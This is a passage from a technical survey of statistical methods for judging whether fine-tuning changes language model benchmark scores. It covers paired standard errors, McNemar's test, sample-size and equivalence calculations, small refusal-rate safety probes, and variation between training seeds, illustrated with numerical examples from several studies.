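The benefit of pairing appears when the variance of $d$ is written out:

$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = \mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

An unpaired comparison keeps the first two terms and drops the third. The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same questions. Miller points out that the random part of each model's answers is independent of the other's, so the covariance comes entirely from how similar the questions' difficulty is for the two models.

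In the example, the variances are 0.240 and 0.233. Without the covariance, they add up to 0.473, and dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives the earlier standard error of 3.1 points. With a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 0.118, so the variance of the difference falls to 0.237 and the standard error to 2.2 points. Pairing therefore reduces the standard error as much as doubling the number of questions would, without any extra model runs. The gain is still not statistically significant, with a 95% interval of −1.3 to +7.3 points and a p-value of 0.17.

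Readers can do this calculation from published results if they know the two standard errors and the correlation $\rho$:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

Miller therefore recommends printing the difference, its standard error and the correlation for each pair of models.

If the questions come in groups, the clustered version adds up the deviations within each group before squaring:

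$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired, clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

When several questions share a passage, the standard error depends on how correlated the differences between the two models' scores are within that passage. This correlation increases when only the fine-tuned model improves on a passage, but not when the passage is hard for both models. With five questions per passage and a correlation of 0.1, the standard error in the example would rise from 2.2 to 2.6 points.

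### McNemar's test

For right-or-wrong marks there is an equivalent test that needs only two counts. The psychologist Quinn McNemar published it in 1947. If the two models are equally able, each question on which they disagree is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. With $g$ questions gained and $l$ lost, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{g-l}{\sqrt{g+l}}$$

In the example, 67 questions were gained, 52 were lost, both models answered 248 correctly, and both missed 133. A fair coin tossed 119 times gives 59.5 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 5.5, so 67 heads is unremarkable. The formula gives $z = 1.4$ and a p-value of 0.17, the same as the paired standard error. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives 0.20. Wang shows that the paired standard error, the bootstrap over questions and this coin-toss test agree closely when there are many disagreements.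 With few disagreements, the exact calculation is safer. For partial credit, the paired standard error still works, or a program can randomly swap the two models' scores on each question and count how often the gap is as large as the real one.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, apply McNemar's test to compressed models, which store some of their numbers at lower precision to reduce the cost of running them. Checking a fine-tuned model for damage is similar, since it also compares a model with a slightly altered copy. On 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, one compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.79 points below the original. The two models' grades differed on 9% of questions, which gives a paired standard error of 0.19 points. The drop is therefore more than four standard errors. Treating the scores as independent would give a standard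 error of 0.44 points, and the drop would be only 1.8 standard errors.

They also reran the uncompressed model with the same command, with other software, on one GPU, and on another type of GPU. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the grades changed, but gains and losses balanced and the test flagged none of these runs. A rule that counted changed answers regardless of direction would have trouble separating such harmless changes from damage.

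The paper's main result, that the test can detect a drop of 0.3 points, rests on a p-value of 0.025 for one of 13 compressed models. That is weak evidence, but the drops of 0.6 points or more are well supported. The test is also one-sided, so it checks only for a decline, which halves the p-value when the score falls. This is reasonable when checking for damage if the developer commits to it before seeing the scores.

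Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, provide the test with no evidence about which model is better. Kübler and colleagues used this to shrink MMLU-Pro by running the original model ten times at a temperature of 0.3 and dropping the questions whose grade never changed, nearly half of the total. The remaining questions contained 86% and 89% of the grade changes in two compressed models. Doing the same for fine-tuning would be risky, because training may teach a model to solve questions that the base model always missed, and this method drops those questions.

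### How much pairing helps in practice

The correlation of 0.5 in the example is a realistic choice. Wang measured the paired standard error for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found a simple rule for evaluations with one answer per question:

$$\mathrm{SE}(A-B)\approx \mathrm{SE}(A)$$

The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For two models of similar accuracy, this is equivalent to a correlation of 0.5 between their per-question results. Readers can use this rule to check a published gain when they know only the score and the number of questions. For a score of 60% on 500 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points, so a gain needs to be about 4.3 points to be significant.

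Wang's explanation is that two similar models have nearly the same chance of success on each question, so their scores differ mainly because of randomness in their answers. Question noise then cancels out of the difference. Under Wang's U-shaped curve, answer noise adds 0.12 to the variance for each model, so the difference has a variance of 0.24, the same as that of a single score.

At that accuracy, two runs of the *same* model would therefore disagree on about 24% of the questions, or 120 out of 500. The example has 119 disagreements, so its 67 gains and 52 losses are about what an unchanged model would produce.

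Once pairing has removed most of the question noise, repeated answers become much more useful than they are for a single score. With $K$ answers per question from each model,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{change}}+\frac{V_{\text{answer},A}+V_{\text{answer},B}}{K}\right)$$

where $V_{\text{change}}$ measures how unevenly the success probabilities differ between the models from question to question. Wang works this out for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them.

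| Method | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging each help modestly alone because they remove different noise. With both, an evaluation on the same 164 problems can detect a gap about a third as large as it could with neither. The Llama 3 report gives unpaired intervals of about 7 points on each side for HumanEval, so readers who combine two of them would need a gap of about 10 points to detect a difference.

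Sampling more answers per question helps most when comparing closely related checkpoints, because a short fine-tuning run changes the success probabilities only a little, so $V_{\text{change}}$ is small. Suppose training raises the success probabilities by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points across questions. On 500 questions, the standard error of the gain would be 2.2 points with one answer per question and 0.8 with ten. The gain would go from inconclusive to very clear (p = 0.0003). For two unrelated models whose probabilities differ with a standard deviation of 30 points, ten answers would reduce the standard error only from 2.6 to 1.5 points.

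Wang shows the effect on two training runs that started from one checkpoint and were evaluated on the 500 software tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Run B scored above run A throughout training, but every score came from the same 500 tasks, so the steadiness of the lead is not evidence about question noise. In an unpaired bootstrap, A was ahead on many of the resampled task sets. With a paired bootstrap, B led by 1.7 standard errors (p = 0.09). Averaging each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors (p = 0.0005).

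In these two runs, question noise in the difference was only about a sixth of the answer noise, which is why averaging worked so well and why the plain curves happened to suggest the right conclusion. The result applies to the average of five late checkpoints in each run, so it doesn't establish that a particular checkpoint is better. It also doesn't account for variation between training seeds.

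### When the rule fails and averaging misleads

Wang notes exceptions to the rule. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models that perform near the level of guessing succeed on different questions by luck, so the paired standard error is close to the unpaired one. This could easily affect a weak base model. The rule also overstates the noise when two near-identical models decode greedily, as with the compressed models above. All the measurements come from tests of correctness, and Wang did not adjust for grouped questions. When answers to individual questions are available, computing the paired standard error directly is better than relying on the rule.

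Averaging can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which one model has a 60% chance of answering each correctly and another has a 61% chance. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is 7 points, too large to tell the models apart. With enough answers per question, the one-point difference becomes certain. But if each model's most common answer over many attempts were used, both would score 100%. Researchers therefore need to decide separately how large a gain must be to matter.

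Wang recommends averaging for controlled experiments on changes such as a new model architecture or training objective, which aren't aimed at the benchmark and aren't expected to concentrate the model's probabilities. Fine-tuning is often aimed at the benchmark and expected to concentrate the probabilities, so even a precisely measured gain may come from that concentration alone.

### How many questions a comparison needs

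Before running an evaluation, a developer can calculate how many questions it takes to detect a gain of a given size. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power,

$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(d)}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{7.85\,\mathrm{Var}(d)}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the true gain. The 1.96 sets the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 places the true gain far enough above it that four out of five experiments succeed. With $\mathrm{Var}(d) = 0.237$ and $\delta = 0.03$, the answer is about 2,060 questions. An unpaired comparison would need about 4,130.

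Miller's figure of 969 questions for a three-point gain should be 727. Miller assumes that each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and that their covariance is 1/24, and combines these to get 1/9. The correct variance of the difference is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. With Miller's value for answer noise and one answer per question, the requirement is about 3,630 instead of 3,900. Both this calculation and the one that gives 2,060 use a correlation of 0.5, but Miller's is between the models' success probabilities. Answer noise reduces the correlation between the marks to about 0.17, which raises the number of questions needed.

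The same formula can be solved for the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true gain that the test would detect 80% of the time. This is 2.8 standard errors, or 6.1 points in the example. If the true gain from training were three points, the paired test on 500 questions would detect it only 28% of the time. Because an observed gain must exceed 4.3 points to be significant, every significant gain would overstate the true one. Significant gains would average about 5.6 points, nearly twice the true gain. Published gains will therefore be overstated if papers report mainly significant results from small benchmarks.

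Comparisons of gained and lost questions need even more data, because only the questions that changed contribute. In a pilot by Xu and colleagues, losses made up 42% of the changed problems for one self-training method and 54% for another. They calculated that detecting a difference like this would take about 249 changed problems per method. The pilot's 112 problems had produced 24 changed problems.

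Kotawala uses the same calculation to check whether a gap is resolved, but writes it as a resolution ratio, $q = N/N^*$, where $N^*$ is the number of questions that the formula gives for the observed gap. The gap is resolved if $q$ is at least 1. In the example, $q$ is 500/2,060, or 0.24, so the benchmark would need to be about four times as long.

Kotawala applied this to 40 comparisons among five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using four tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Eleven comparisons were unresolved: all seven with gaps of 2 points or less and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. All comparisons with larger gaps were resolved. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, two models differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions. McNemar's test gave p = 0.049, the exact version gave p = 0.054, and $q$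 was about one half.

Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair, $q$ contains no information beyond the p-value. $q$ is also affected by the noise in the observed gap. It is useful for showing readers how much larger a benchmark would have to be. For planning, the developer should choose in advance the smallest gain worth detecting and put that into the formula.

### An easy mistake with power calculators

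Most power calculators assume two independent groups, so users who want a paired design may multiply the output by $1-\rho$. Kotawala shows that this can give half the correct sample size. For models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$, the correct number is 1,028 questions. A common formula gives 736, and multiplying by 0.7 reduces that to 515. A study with 515 questions would have about 51% power instead of the expected 80%.

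The shortcut omits a factor of two from the variance. For two models with accuracy near $p$, the difference between their scores has a variance of about $2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$, because both scores are noisy. The shortcut uses $p(1-p)(1-\rho)$, which includes the noise of only one model.

Kotawala reports that Jacob Cohen's 1988 textbook, the program G*Power and the R package pwr all give a sample size of 736, while Python's statsmodels gives 1,471. This list of affected tools is doubtful, because the two-group function in pwr is built on the calculation for two independent groups, which need about 1,470 each. A sample of 736 is right for comparing one model with a fixed, known rate. It is still easy to pick the wrong calculation in software that offers both. Entering 65% and 60% shows which one a calculator is using. If it returns about 1,470, multiplying by $1-\rho$ is correct, and if it returns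 about 736, the result also has to be doubled.

### Behavioural probes with few prompts

Developers often check whether fine-tuning has weakened a model's safety training by giving it a set of harmful requests and counting refusals. These sets tend to be much smaller than capability benchmarks. Xu and colleagues began with ten prompts and saw the refusal rate fall by 10 points after self-training. The fall was in line with published reports that fine-tuning erodes safety, but it came from a single prompt changing from refusal to compliance.

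They then wrote a probe with 50 prompts, sampled four answers to each, and ran it three times on the same saved checkpoints. For the model trained on its own majority-vote answers, the refusal rate changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The 95% interval for the second run was −19.6 to −3.4, so someone who had done only that run could have reported a significant loss of safety.

The 200 answers per checkpoint came from only 50 prompts, so the variance was 1.8 to 2.8 times what 200 independent answers would give. After allowing for this, the minimum detectable change was 9 to 12 points. With ten similar prompts, it would have been 20 to 26 points. Detecting smaller changes would require many more prompts, not more answers to each prompt.

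In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) found similar limits when fine-tuning two small models on medical advice. A set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points. After fine-tuning on correct advice alone, Qwen3.5-9B refused 79% of the requests, down from 87%, a drop too small to distinguish from noise. When Kaplan turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning, the same fine-tuning lowered refusals by 31 points, so the first result would have been a poor basis for declaring the fine-tuning safe.

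Detecting a difference in rare behaviours requires especially large samples. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Thousands of answers to the same eight questions would not count as independent.

### Testing for no harm

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no change. They may also be compatible with a large change, especially if the test is small. A developer who wants to report that fine-tuning did no harm could therefore get a non-significant result by using very few prompts.

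An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable change, and starts from the assumption that the true change is at least that large. The developer then runs two one-sided tests, one against a rise as large as the margin and one against an equally large fall. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the developer can claim that the change lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. A small sample widens the interval, which makes the claim harder to support.

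If only a decline would matter, a single one-sided test, usually called a non-inferiority test, is enough. In the running example, the 90% interval for the gain is −0.6 to +6.6 points. This interval is too wide to show equivalence within 5 points, but it rules out a loss of 2 points or more. The data don't establish that the training helped, but they are good evidence that it did no serious damage on this kind of question.

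Ruling out small losses takes a lot of data. If training left the true average score unchanged and the variance of the difference were 0.24, a developer would need about 3,700 questions for an 80% chance of ruling out a two-point loss. If grades changed on only 10% of questions, about 1,550 would be enough.

Two studies show how the results of an equivalence test can differ from those of an ordinary significance test. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, compared each model's accuracy in the two languages on 900 matched pairs of puzzles. McNemar's test found a significant difference for four models, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, and all four models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. Those models do perform differently in the two languages, but by less than the benchmark's designers consider important. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural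 Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which tests models on turning written instructions into workflows, used 635 paired items and a margin of 5 points. One model passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2, while the best result from GPT-4.1 would have needed a margin of 12 points to pass. Both conclusions depend on the margin, and a wide one can make almost any change look harmless, so the developer should set it before seeing the results.

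For the refusal probe, Xu and colleagues don't claim that self-training left safety intact, only that any change is smaller than about 11 points. They base this bound on the minimum detectable change, but a test with 80% power misses a change of that size one time in five, so a confidence interval is a better basis. The three runs average −4.5 points, and the lower end of a 90% interval around that average would fall between −8 and −11, depending on how much of the noise comes from the choice of prompts. Their bound is therefore about right, but it is far too loose to reassure a developer who cares about a five-point loss.

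Kaplan reports the smallest margin that each null result would support. One measure was how often a model turned down chances to expand its own resources or access. With reasoning on, a model whose fine-tuning data contained 75% harmful medical advice scored within 3 points of one trained only on correct advice. The interval for this difference left out variation between servers, which could add about 3 points at most, but it still excluded any large change in the model as tested. With reasoning off, the model trained on the harmful data scored 30 points lower than the one trained only on correct advice. An equivalence result therefore applies only to the settings tested.

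## How much scores differ between training runs

A paired comparison treats both checkpoints as fixed, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs. Few studies train the same recipe more than once, and those that do report gaps between runs ranging from a third of a point to ten points.

### What a training seed changes

In supervised fine-tuning, the seed sets the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples. LoRA, the usual kind of adapter, adds the product of two small matrices to each weight matrix it adapts. One small matrix starts at zero and the other at random values, so the model in every run starts out behaving exactly like the base model. The random values limit which changes the first training steps can make, so runs with different seeds diverge from those steps onward. The order of the examples determines which ones share a batch and which come late in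 training, when the steps are usually smaller.

The seed matters more in reinforcement learning because the model generates its own training data. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm, the model makes several attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and the update makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem. For example, if a model solves a problem 10% of the time and makes eight attempts, there is a 43% chance that all eight fail. Under another seed, one attempt may succeed, and the update then makes that solution more likely. Fixing the seed may not make an RL run repeatable, since rounding differences on a busy server can change an attempt and therefore the training data.

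Xu and colleagues saw an extreme case of this feedback. They trained Qwen3-8B by RL three times on the same problems in the same order, rewarding answers that agreed with the majority of the model's own attempts. In the first round, the majority answer was right on 77.0% to 77.9% of the problems across the three runs. All three runs collapsed into endless repetition, but one collapsed after one update, another after two and the third after three.

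### Earlier evidence from BERT

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) reports hundreds of fine-tuning runs on each of four tasks, all using BERT, an earlier language model used mainly to classify text. Only the random seeds differed between runs. The seeds determined the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the training data, which contributed about equally to the variation in scores. On small training sets, many runs failed partway through.

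Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2021), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, traced the failures to vanishing gradients, where the training signal shrinks to almost nothing as it passes back through the model's layers. A small learning rate, a correction to the optimiser and longer training made failures much rarer. Even with these changes, successful runs that fitted the training data equally well got noticeably different test scores.

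### One Greek recipe, three seeds

The same distinction matters for Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three Greek runs. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 36-billion-parameter model, on about 60,000 questions with worked reasoning in Greek, and tested each checkpoint on the same 1,000 questions with greedy decoding.

| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Words of reasoning |
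|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 132 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 148 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 152 |

Evaluation noise is unlikely to explain the low score. A later rerun of the full benchmark on another checkpoint reproduced all 5,156 of that checkpoint's original answers exactly.

Most of the drop comes from the logic part of the test. The overall score is the average of the mathematics, commonsense and logic scores. Between seeds 42 and 43, the logic score fell by 20.6 points, which accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points lost overall. The average of the other two scores fell by about one point.

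The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and the logic score averages the success rates on the three kinds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that one change of seed cut the success rate on true statements from 84.7% to 17.3% but did not change the other two rates. The model had started answering "unknown" where it used to answer "true". A 67-point fall on one of the three kinds lowers the logic score by about 22 points and the overall score by 7.5, so this change alone could produce the whole collapse. They interpret it as a change in the model's default answer, not a loss of reasoning ability.

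One proposed explanation is that the recipe occasionally fails, with about one run in three landing 8 points low. The pattern of scores gives this some support. Two runs are 0.2 points apart and the third is 7.5 points below them, and normally distributed noise would produce three scores that lopsided only about 4% of the time. But three runs are too few to pin down the failure rate, since one failure in three is compatible with any rate from about 1% to 91%.

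If a third of runs fail and the rest agree closely, two single runs will differ by about 7.6 points 44% of the time and hardly at all otherwise. If scores vary smoothly with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, half of all pairs will differ by more than 4.2 points. A developer can often detect a failed run without looking at its accuracy, and here the 41% of answers without the requested final line would have been a clear warning. Rejecting such runs is fair if the rule is set in advance and applies equally to every recipe. Smooth variation has no such sign, and a developer can reduce its effect only by averaging over more runs.

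Two other measurements were stable. In all three runs the model reasoned almost entirely in Greek and used 132 to 152 words. The base model never reasoned in Greek on these questions and used a median of 1,010 words, so the choice of seed can't explain either change. Kirouane and Petrocheilos consider the word count better evidence of stability, because the share of Greek text was already at its maximum and couldn't vary upwards. Behaviour isn't always more stable than accuracy, though, since the rate of missing final lines ranged from 3% to 41%.

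They also say that training noise was "roughly twice as large" as sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points, but they don't specify which measure of training noise they mean. The 3.4 is presumably half the width of a 95% interval, because a standard error on 1,000 questions would be much smaller. In that case, "twice" fits only if they compared it with the 7.7-point range between the best and worst runs, which is a different kind of quantity. The standard deviations are 1.7 points for sampling error and 4.4 for training noise, a ratio of about 2.5. But their 95% interval for the 4.4 extends from 2.3 to 27.7, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 16. Training noise was probably larger than sampling error, but three runs are too few to tell by how much.

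### Other repeated runs from 2026

Several other studies from 2026 trained a recipe more than once, usually to check a new method against a baseline:

- Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with GRPO under three seeds.
- Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They tried three rewards with three seeds each.
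- Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, compared GRPO with Cue-GRPO, a variant that gives more credit to rarer kinds of correct solution, on 90 AIME problems.
- Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared GRPO with a variant that gives more credit to tokens where the model was nearly undecided.

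Xu and colleagues also compared two kinds of self-training by imitation. One, called STaR, trains the model on its own solutions that match the answer key. The other trains it on solutions that match its own majority answer. The loss-to-gain ratio is the number of problems a model lost through training divided by the number it gained.

| Study | What it measured | Result for each run | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
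| Liu and colleagues | GRPO on Qwen3-4B, average of six benchmarks | 22.93, 22.95, 23.25 | 0.3 points |
| Shan and colleagues | GRPO, average of six benchmarks | 50.22, 50.16, 49.50 | 0.7 points |
| Jayadas and colleagues | Reward for word overlap and format, 180 steps | 32.2, 29.2, 30.8 | 3.0 points |
| Jayadas and colleagues | Reward for exact matches only, 180 steps | 30.1, 26.4, 24.9 | 5.2 points |
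| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | SFT, average of three parts | 76.2, 68.7, 76.4 | 7.7 points |
| Liu and colleagues | GRPO on MiniCPM5-2B, average of six benchmarks | 31.0, 29.8, 34.7, 26.8, 24.7 | 10.0 points |
| Cao and colleagues | Lead of Cue-GRPO over GRPO, pass@1 | −0.1, +1.0, −0.5 | 1.5 points |
| Cao and colleagues | Lead of Cue-GRPO over GRPO, pass@256 | +3.4, +4.4, +2.3 | 2.1 points |
| Xu and colleagues | Loss-to-gain ratio, STaR | 0.70, 0.74, 0.45 | 0.29 |
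| Xu and colleagues | Loss-to-gain ratio, majority vote | 0.55, 1.53, 1.33 | 0.98 |

The seeds in these studies control different things. In the search-agent study, they set the order of the data and the sampling of the model's attempts. In the study by Liu and colleagues, they determine which 2,048 problems are used for training, while the optimisation seed stays fixed. The ten-point range on MiniCPM5-2B may therefore come partly from differences in the training problems.

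### Why some ranges are narrow and others wide

Scores differ between runs because of answer noise as well as training noise, and answer noise alone may explain the narrowest ranges. Three GRPO runs by Shan and colleagues, with 16 answers per problem, scored 26.5%, 24.2% and 24.6% on AIME'24, a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested a small reasoning model with a similar score and found a standard deviation of 4.8 points between single passes. Averaging 16 answers per problem would reduce that to 1.2 points, which matches the spread between the GRPO runs.

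The same holds for their six-benchmark average. Three of the benchmarks have 40 problems or fewer. If each of these contributes 1.2 points of answer noise and the larger ones contribute almost none, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.35 points, close to the observed 0.40. The runs therefore show no clear sign of training noise, but there are only three runs, so the true standard deviation could still be 2.5 points.

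Even such a narrow range can matter when the methods' scores are close. In the main results, VC-PPO, a method that trains a second model to predict success, led GRPO by 0.17 points on the six-benchmark average. Averaged over three runs of each method, the lead was 0.89 points.

Averaging over benchmarks narrows the range of scores between runs when the benchmarks' errors are independent. The three GRPO runs by Shan and colleagues span about 2 points on AIME'24 and on Minerva, another mathematics benchmark, but only 0.7 on the average of all six. In the MiniCPM5-2B runs by Liu and colleagues, the average of six benchmarks still spans ten points, even with 32 answers per problem. The two lowest-scoring GRPO runs there wrote answers averaging 652 and 831 tokens, although training allowed up to 10,240. A model that learns to stop reasoning early is likely to lose points on all the hard benchmarks,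 so averaging them can't cancel the error. Across the ten MiniCPM runs of both methods, the correlation between answer length and score was 0.87. Answer length is worth recording for every run, although this correlation doesn't prove that short answers caused the low scores.

With the same GRPO recipe, Qwen3-4B's scores had a range of only 0.3 points across runs. Although there were few runs, chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference in spread. Training noise depends on the model as well as the algorithm, so applying a figure measured on one model to another is risky.

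Even with 51,713 questions per checkpoint, the search agents' scores under a single reward differed by 3 to 5 points between seeds. Seed 42 scored 3.0, 3.0 and 3.7 points higher than seed 43 under the three rewards. Runs with the same seed trained on the data in the same order, which may have raised or lowered the scores under all three rewards together. Seed 44's rank relative to the other two seeds varied by reward.

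The range also depends on when training stops. If every search-agent run is cut at 180 steps, the exact-match reward ranks last for all three seeds. Jayadas and colleagues also compared the runs at lengths that differed by seed (up to 180, 230 and 312 steps). The exact-match reward then ranked last for only two seeds, because its score for seed 44 had risen from 24.9% to 31.8%. Its low score at step 180 may have been due to a slow start rather than an unlucky seed. Each score also comes from the best of many checkpoints, chosen using the test questions, which inflates all the scores and could affect the ranking.

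More training doesn't always reduce the differences between runs. The three RL runs by Xu and colleagues began almost identically but collapsed at different times, so the seed's apparent effect would depend on the round measured.

How much scores differ between runs also seems to depend on the source of the training signal. In only three runs of each method, tested on 175 problems, STaR raised accuracy by 5.6 to 6.9 points, while majority-vote training changed it by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. A plausible reason is that majority voting trains the model on its own mistakes when the majority is wrong, whereas STaR uses an answer key to remove them.

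On AIME, the same paper compared majority-vote training with training on solutions from a stronger model, using three runs of each. It sampled 128 answers to each of 60 problems, which kept the noise from sampling answers below about 0.6 points in a before-and-after change. Majority-vote training changed accuracy by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points, while training on the stronger model's solutions raised it by 13.0, 14.7 and 15.8. The standard deviations across runs weren't very different, at 2.4 points for majority voting and 1.4 for the stronger model's solutions. The gain from the stronger model's solutions is convincing mainly because it is so large, whereas the average gain from majority voting is less than one point.

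Cao and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem, so noise from sampling answers changes their pass@1 scores by at most about 0.2 points. GRPO scored 8.4%, 7.6% and 8.7% with the three seeds, and Cue-GRPO scored 8.3%, 8.6% and 8.2%. Their main results use the second seed, where Cue-GRPO leads by a full point, mostly because that GRPO run was unusually weak. When a baseline is trained only once, an unlucky run can make the new method look better than it is.

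### Which noise a gain has to beat

Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the variation between seeds as "the null against which every measured effect has to be read". By this standard, a gain smaller than the usual gap between seeds is not a finding, no matter how many questions the benchmark has. Wang's tests do not account for training noise and can show only whether one checkpoint is better than another on questions like those in the benchmark.

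The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. Seeds 42 and 43 of the Greek recipe differ by 7.5 points, which is more than four standard errors if the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points. A significance test would correctly show that the first checkpoint is better on such questions, which is a reason to choose it over the second. But the same recipe produced both checkpoints, so the difference can't be evidence for one recipe over another. The same limit applies to Wang's comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified.

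Readers of Cao and colleagues' main result could easily mistake evidence that one checkpoint is better for evidence that the training method is better. With seed 42, Cue-GRPO produced more correct answers than GRPO on 29 AIME problems and fewer on 15 (p = 0.049). The average difference was also in Cue-GRPO's favor, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 4.1 more correct answers out of 256. This is reasonable evidence that the Cue-GRPO checkpoint is better than the GRPO checkpoint for that seed. With the other two seeds, however, GRPO had the higher pass@1, so there is little reason to expect another run of Cue-GRPO to improve pass@1 over GRPO.

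Judging every claim by the variation between seeds causes the opposite mistake of dismissing real differences between individual models. The Greek study's released Qwen checkpoint scored 73.7% on the full benchmark of 5,156 questions, compared with 80.6% for its base model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos don't attribute this 6.9-point loss to the recipe because it is smaller than the 7.7-point range between seeds. That is sensible for a claim about the recipe. For a claim about this checkpoint's ability, the loss is real, at more than eight standard errors, although much of it comes from answers that lack the requested final line.

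Even for recipe claims, the 7.7-point range is a poor threshold. If training noise were normal with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, a single run would have to differ from its fixed base model by about 8.6 points to be significant. Two recipes with one run each would have to differ by about 12.2 points, because both scores contain training noise. If the noise instead comes from occasional failures, 7.7 points is far too strict for comparing two runs that did not fail. The paper also applies this range to other models and recipes, which it acknowledges is an assumption.

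Repeated training runs don't replace Wang's kind of test, because they are usually scored on the same questions. Cue-GRPO beats GRPO with all three seeds at pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 answers is correct, but only by three, four and two problems out of 90. With seed 42, where the lead was largest, Cue-GRPO solved eight problems that GRPO missed and GRPO solved four that Cue-GRPO missed, a split that chance would easily produce (p = 0.39). Cue-GRPO answered those eight problems correctly in only 12 of 2,048 attempts. The agreement between seeds is some evidence that Cue-GRPO helps on these 90 problems, but a different set of competition problems could still reverse a lead this small.

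## Testing a training recipe from a handful of runs

A claim about a training recipe applies to future runs, because anyone who adopts the recipe will train with a new seed. The evidence for the claim is a sample of training runs, just as the evidence for a checkpoint's ability is a sample of questions. With one run per recipe, the sample size is one, regardless of how many questions are used to evaluate the checkpoint.

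### Why more questions can't replace runs

Suppose two recipes each produce one checkpoint, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, as in the Greek study. With the paired variance from the earlier example, the difference between the checkpoints has a standard error of 6.6 points on 500 questions. Using 5,000 questions reduces it only to 6.3, and no number of questions can bring it below 6.2 (4.4 × √2). Five runs of each recipe on the original 500 questions would reduce it to 3.5 points or less.

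A single run per recipe also provides no spread from which to estimate the noise.

With only one run of each recipe, a null result is as uncertain as a gain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model on the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning and another on 15,607 random examples. The models scored 69.5 and 69.0, and the researchers concluded that this kind of data selection has no effect. Based on their own estimate of training noise, the 95% interval for the benefit of selection runs from about −12 to +13 points. They had predicted a gain of more than 2 points, which two runs can't rule out.

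### How many runs a comparison needs

The formula for the number of runs per recipe is the one for the number of questions, with runs in place of questions:

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across runs of one recipe and $\Delta$ is the true difference between the recipes. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, and for 90% power $z_\beta$ is 1.28. The factor of 2 appears because both recipes' averages are noisy.

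Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied this formula to their own results. For their largest effect, 6.3 points, it gives 2 × (3.24 × 4.4 / 6.3)² = 10.2, so they needed about 11 runs per recipe. For an effect of 3.2 points they needed about 40. They could not do that many runs in either case. Accepting 80% power would lower the figures to 8 and 30. The formula treats $\sigma$ as known, and estimating it from the same runs adds about one run per recipe.

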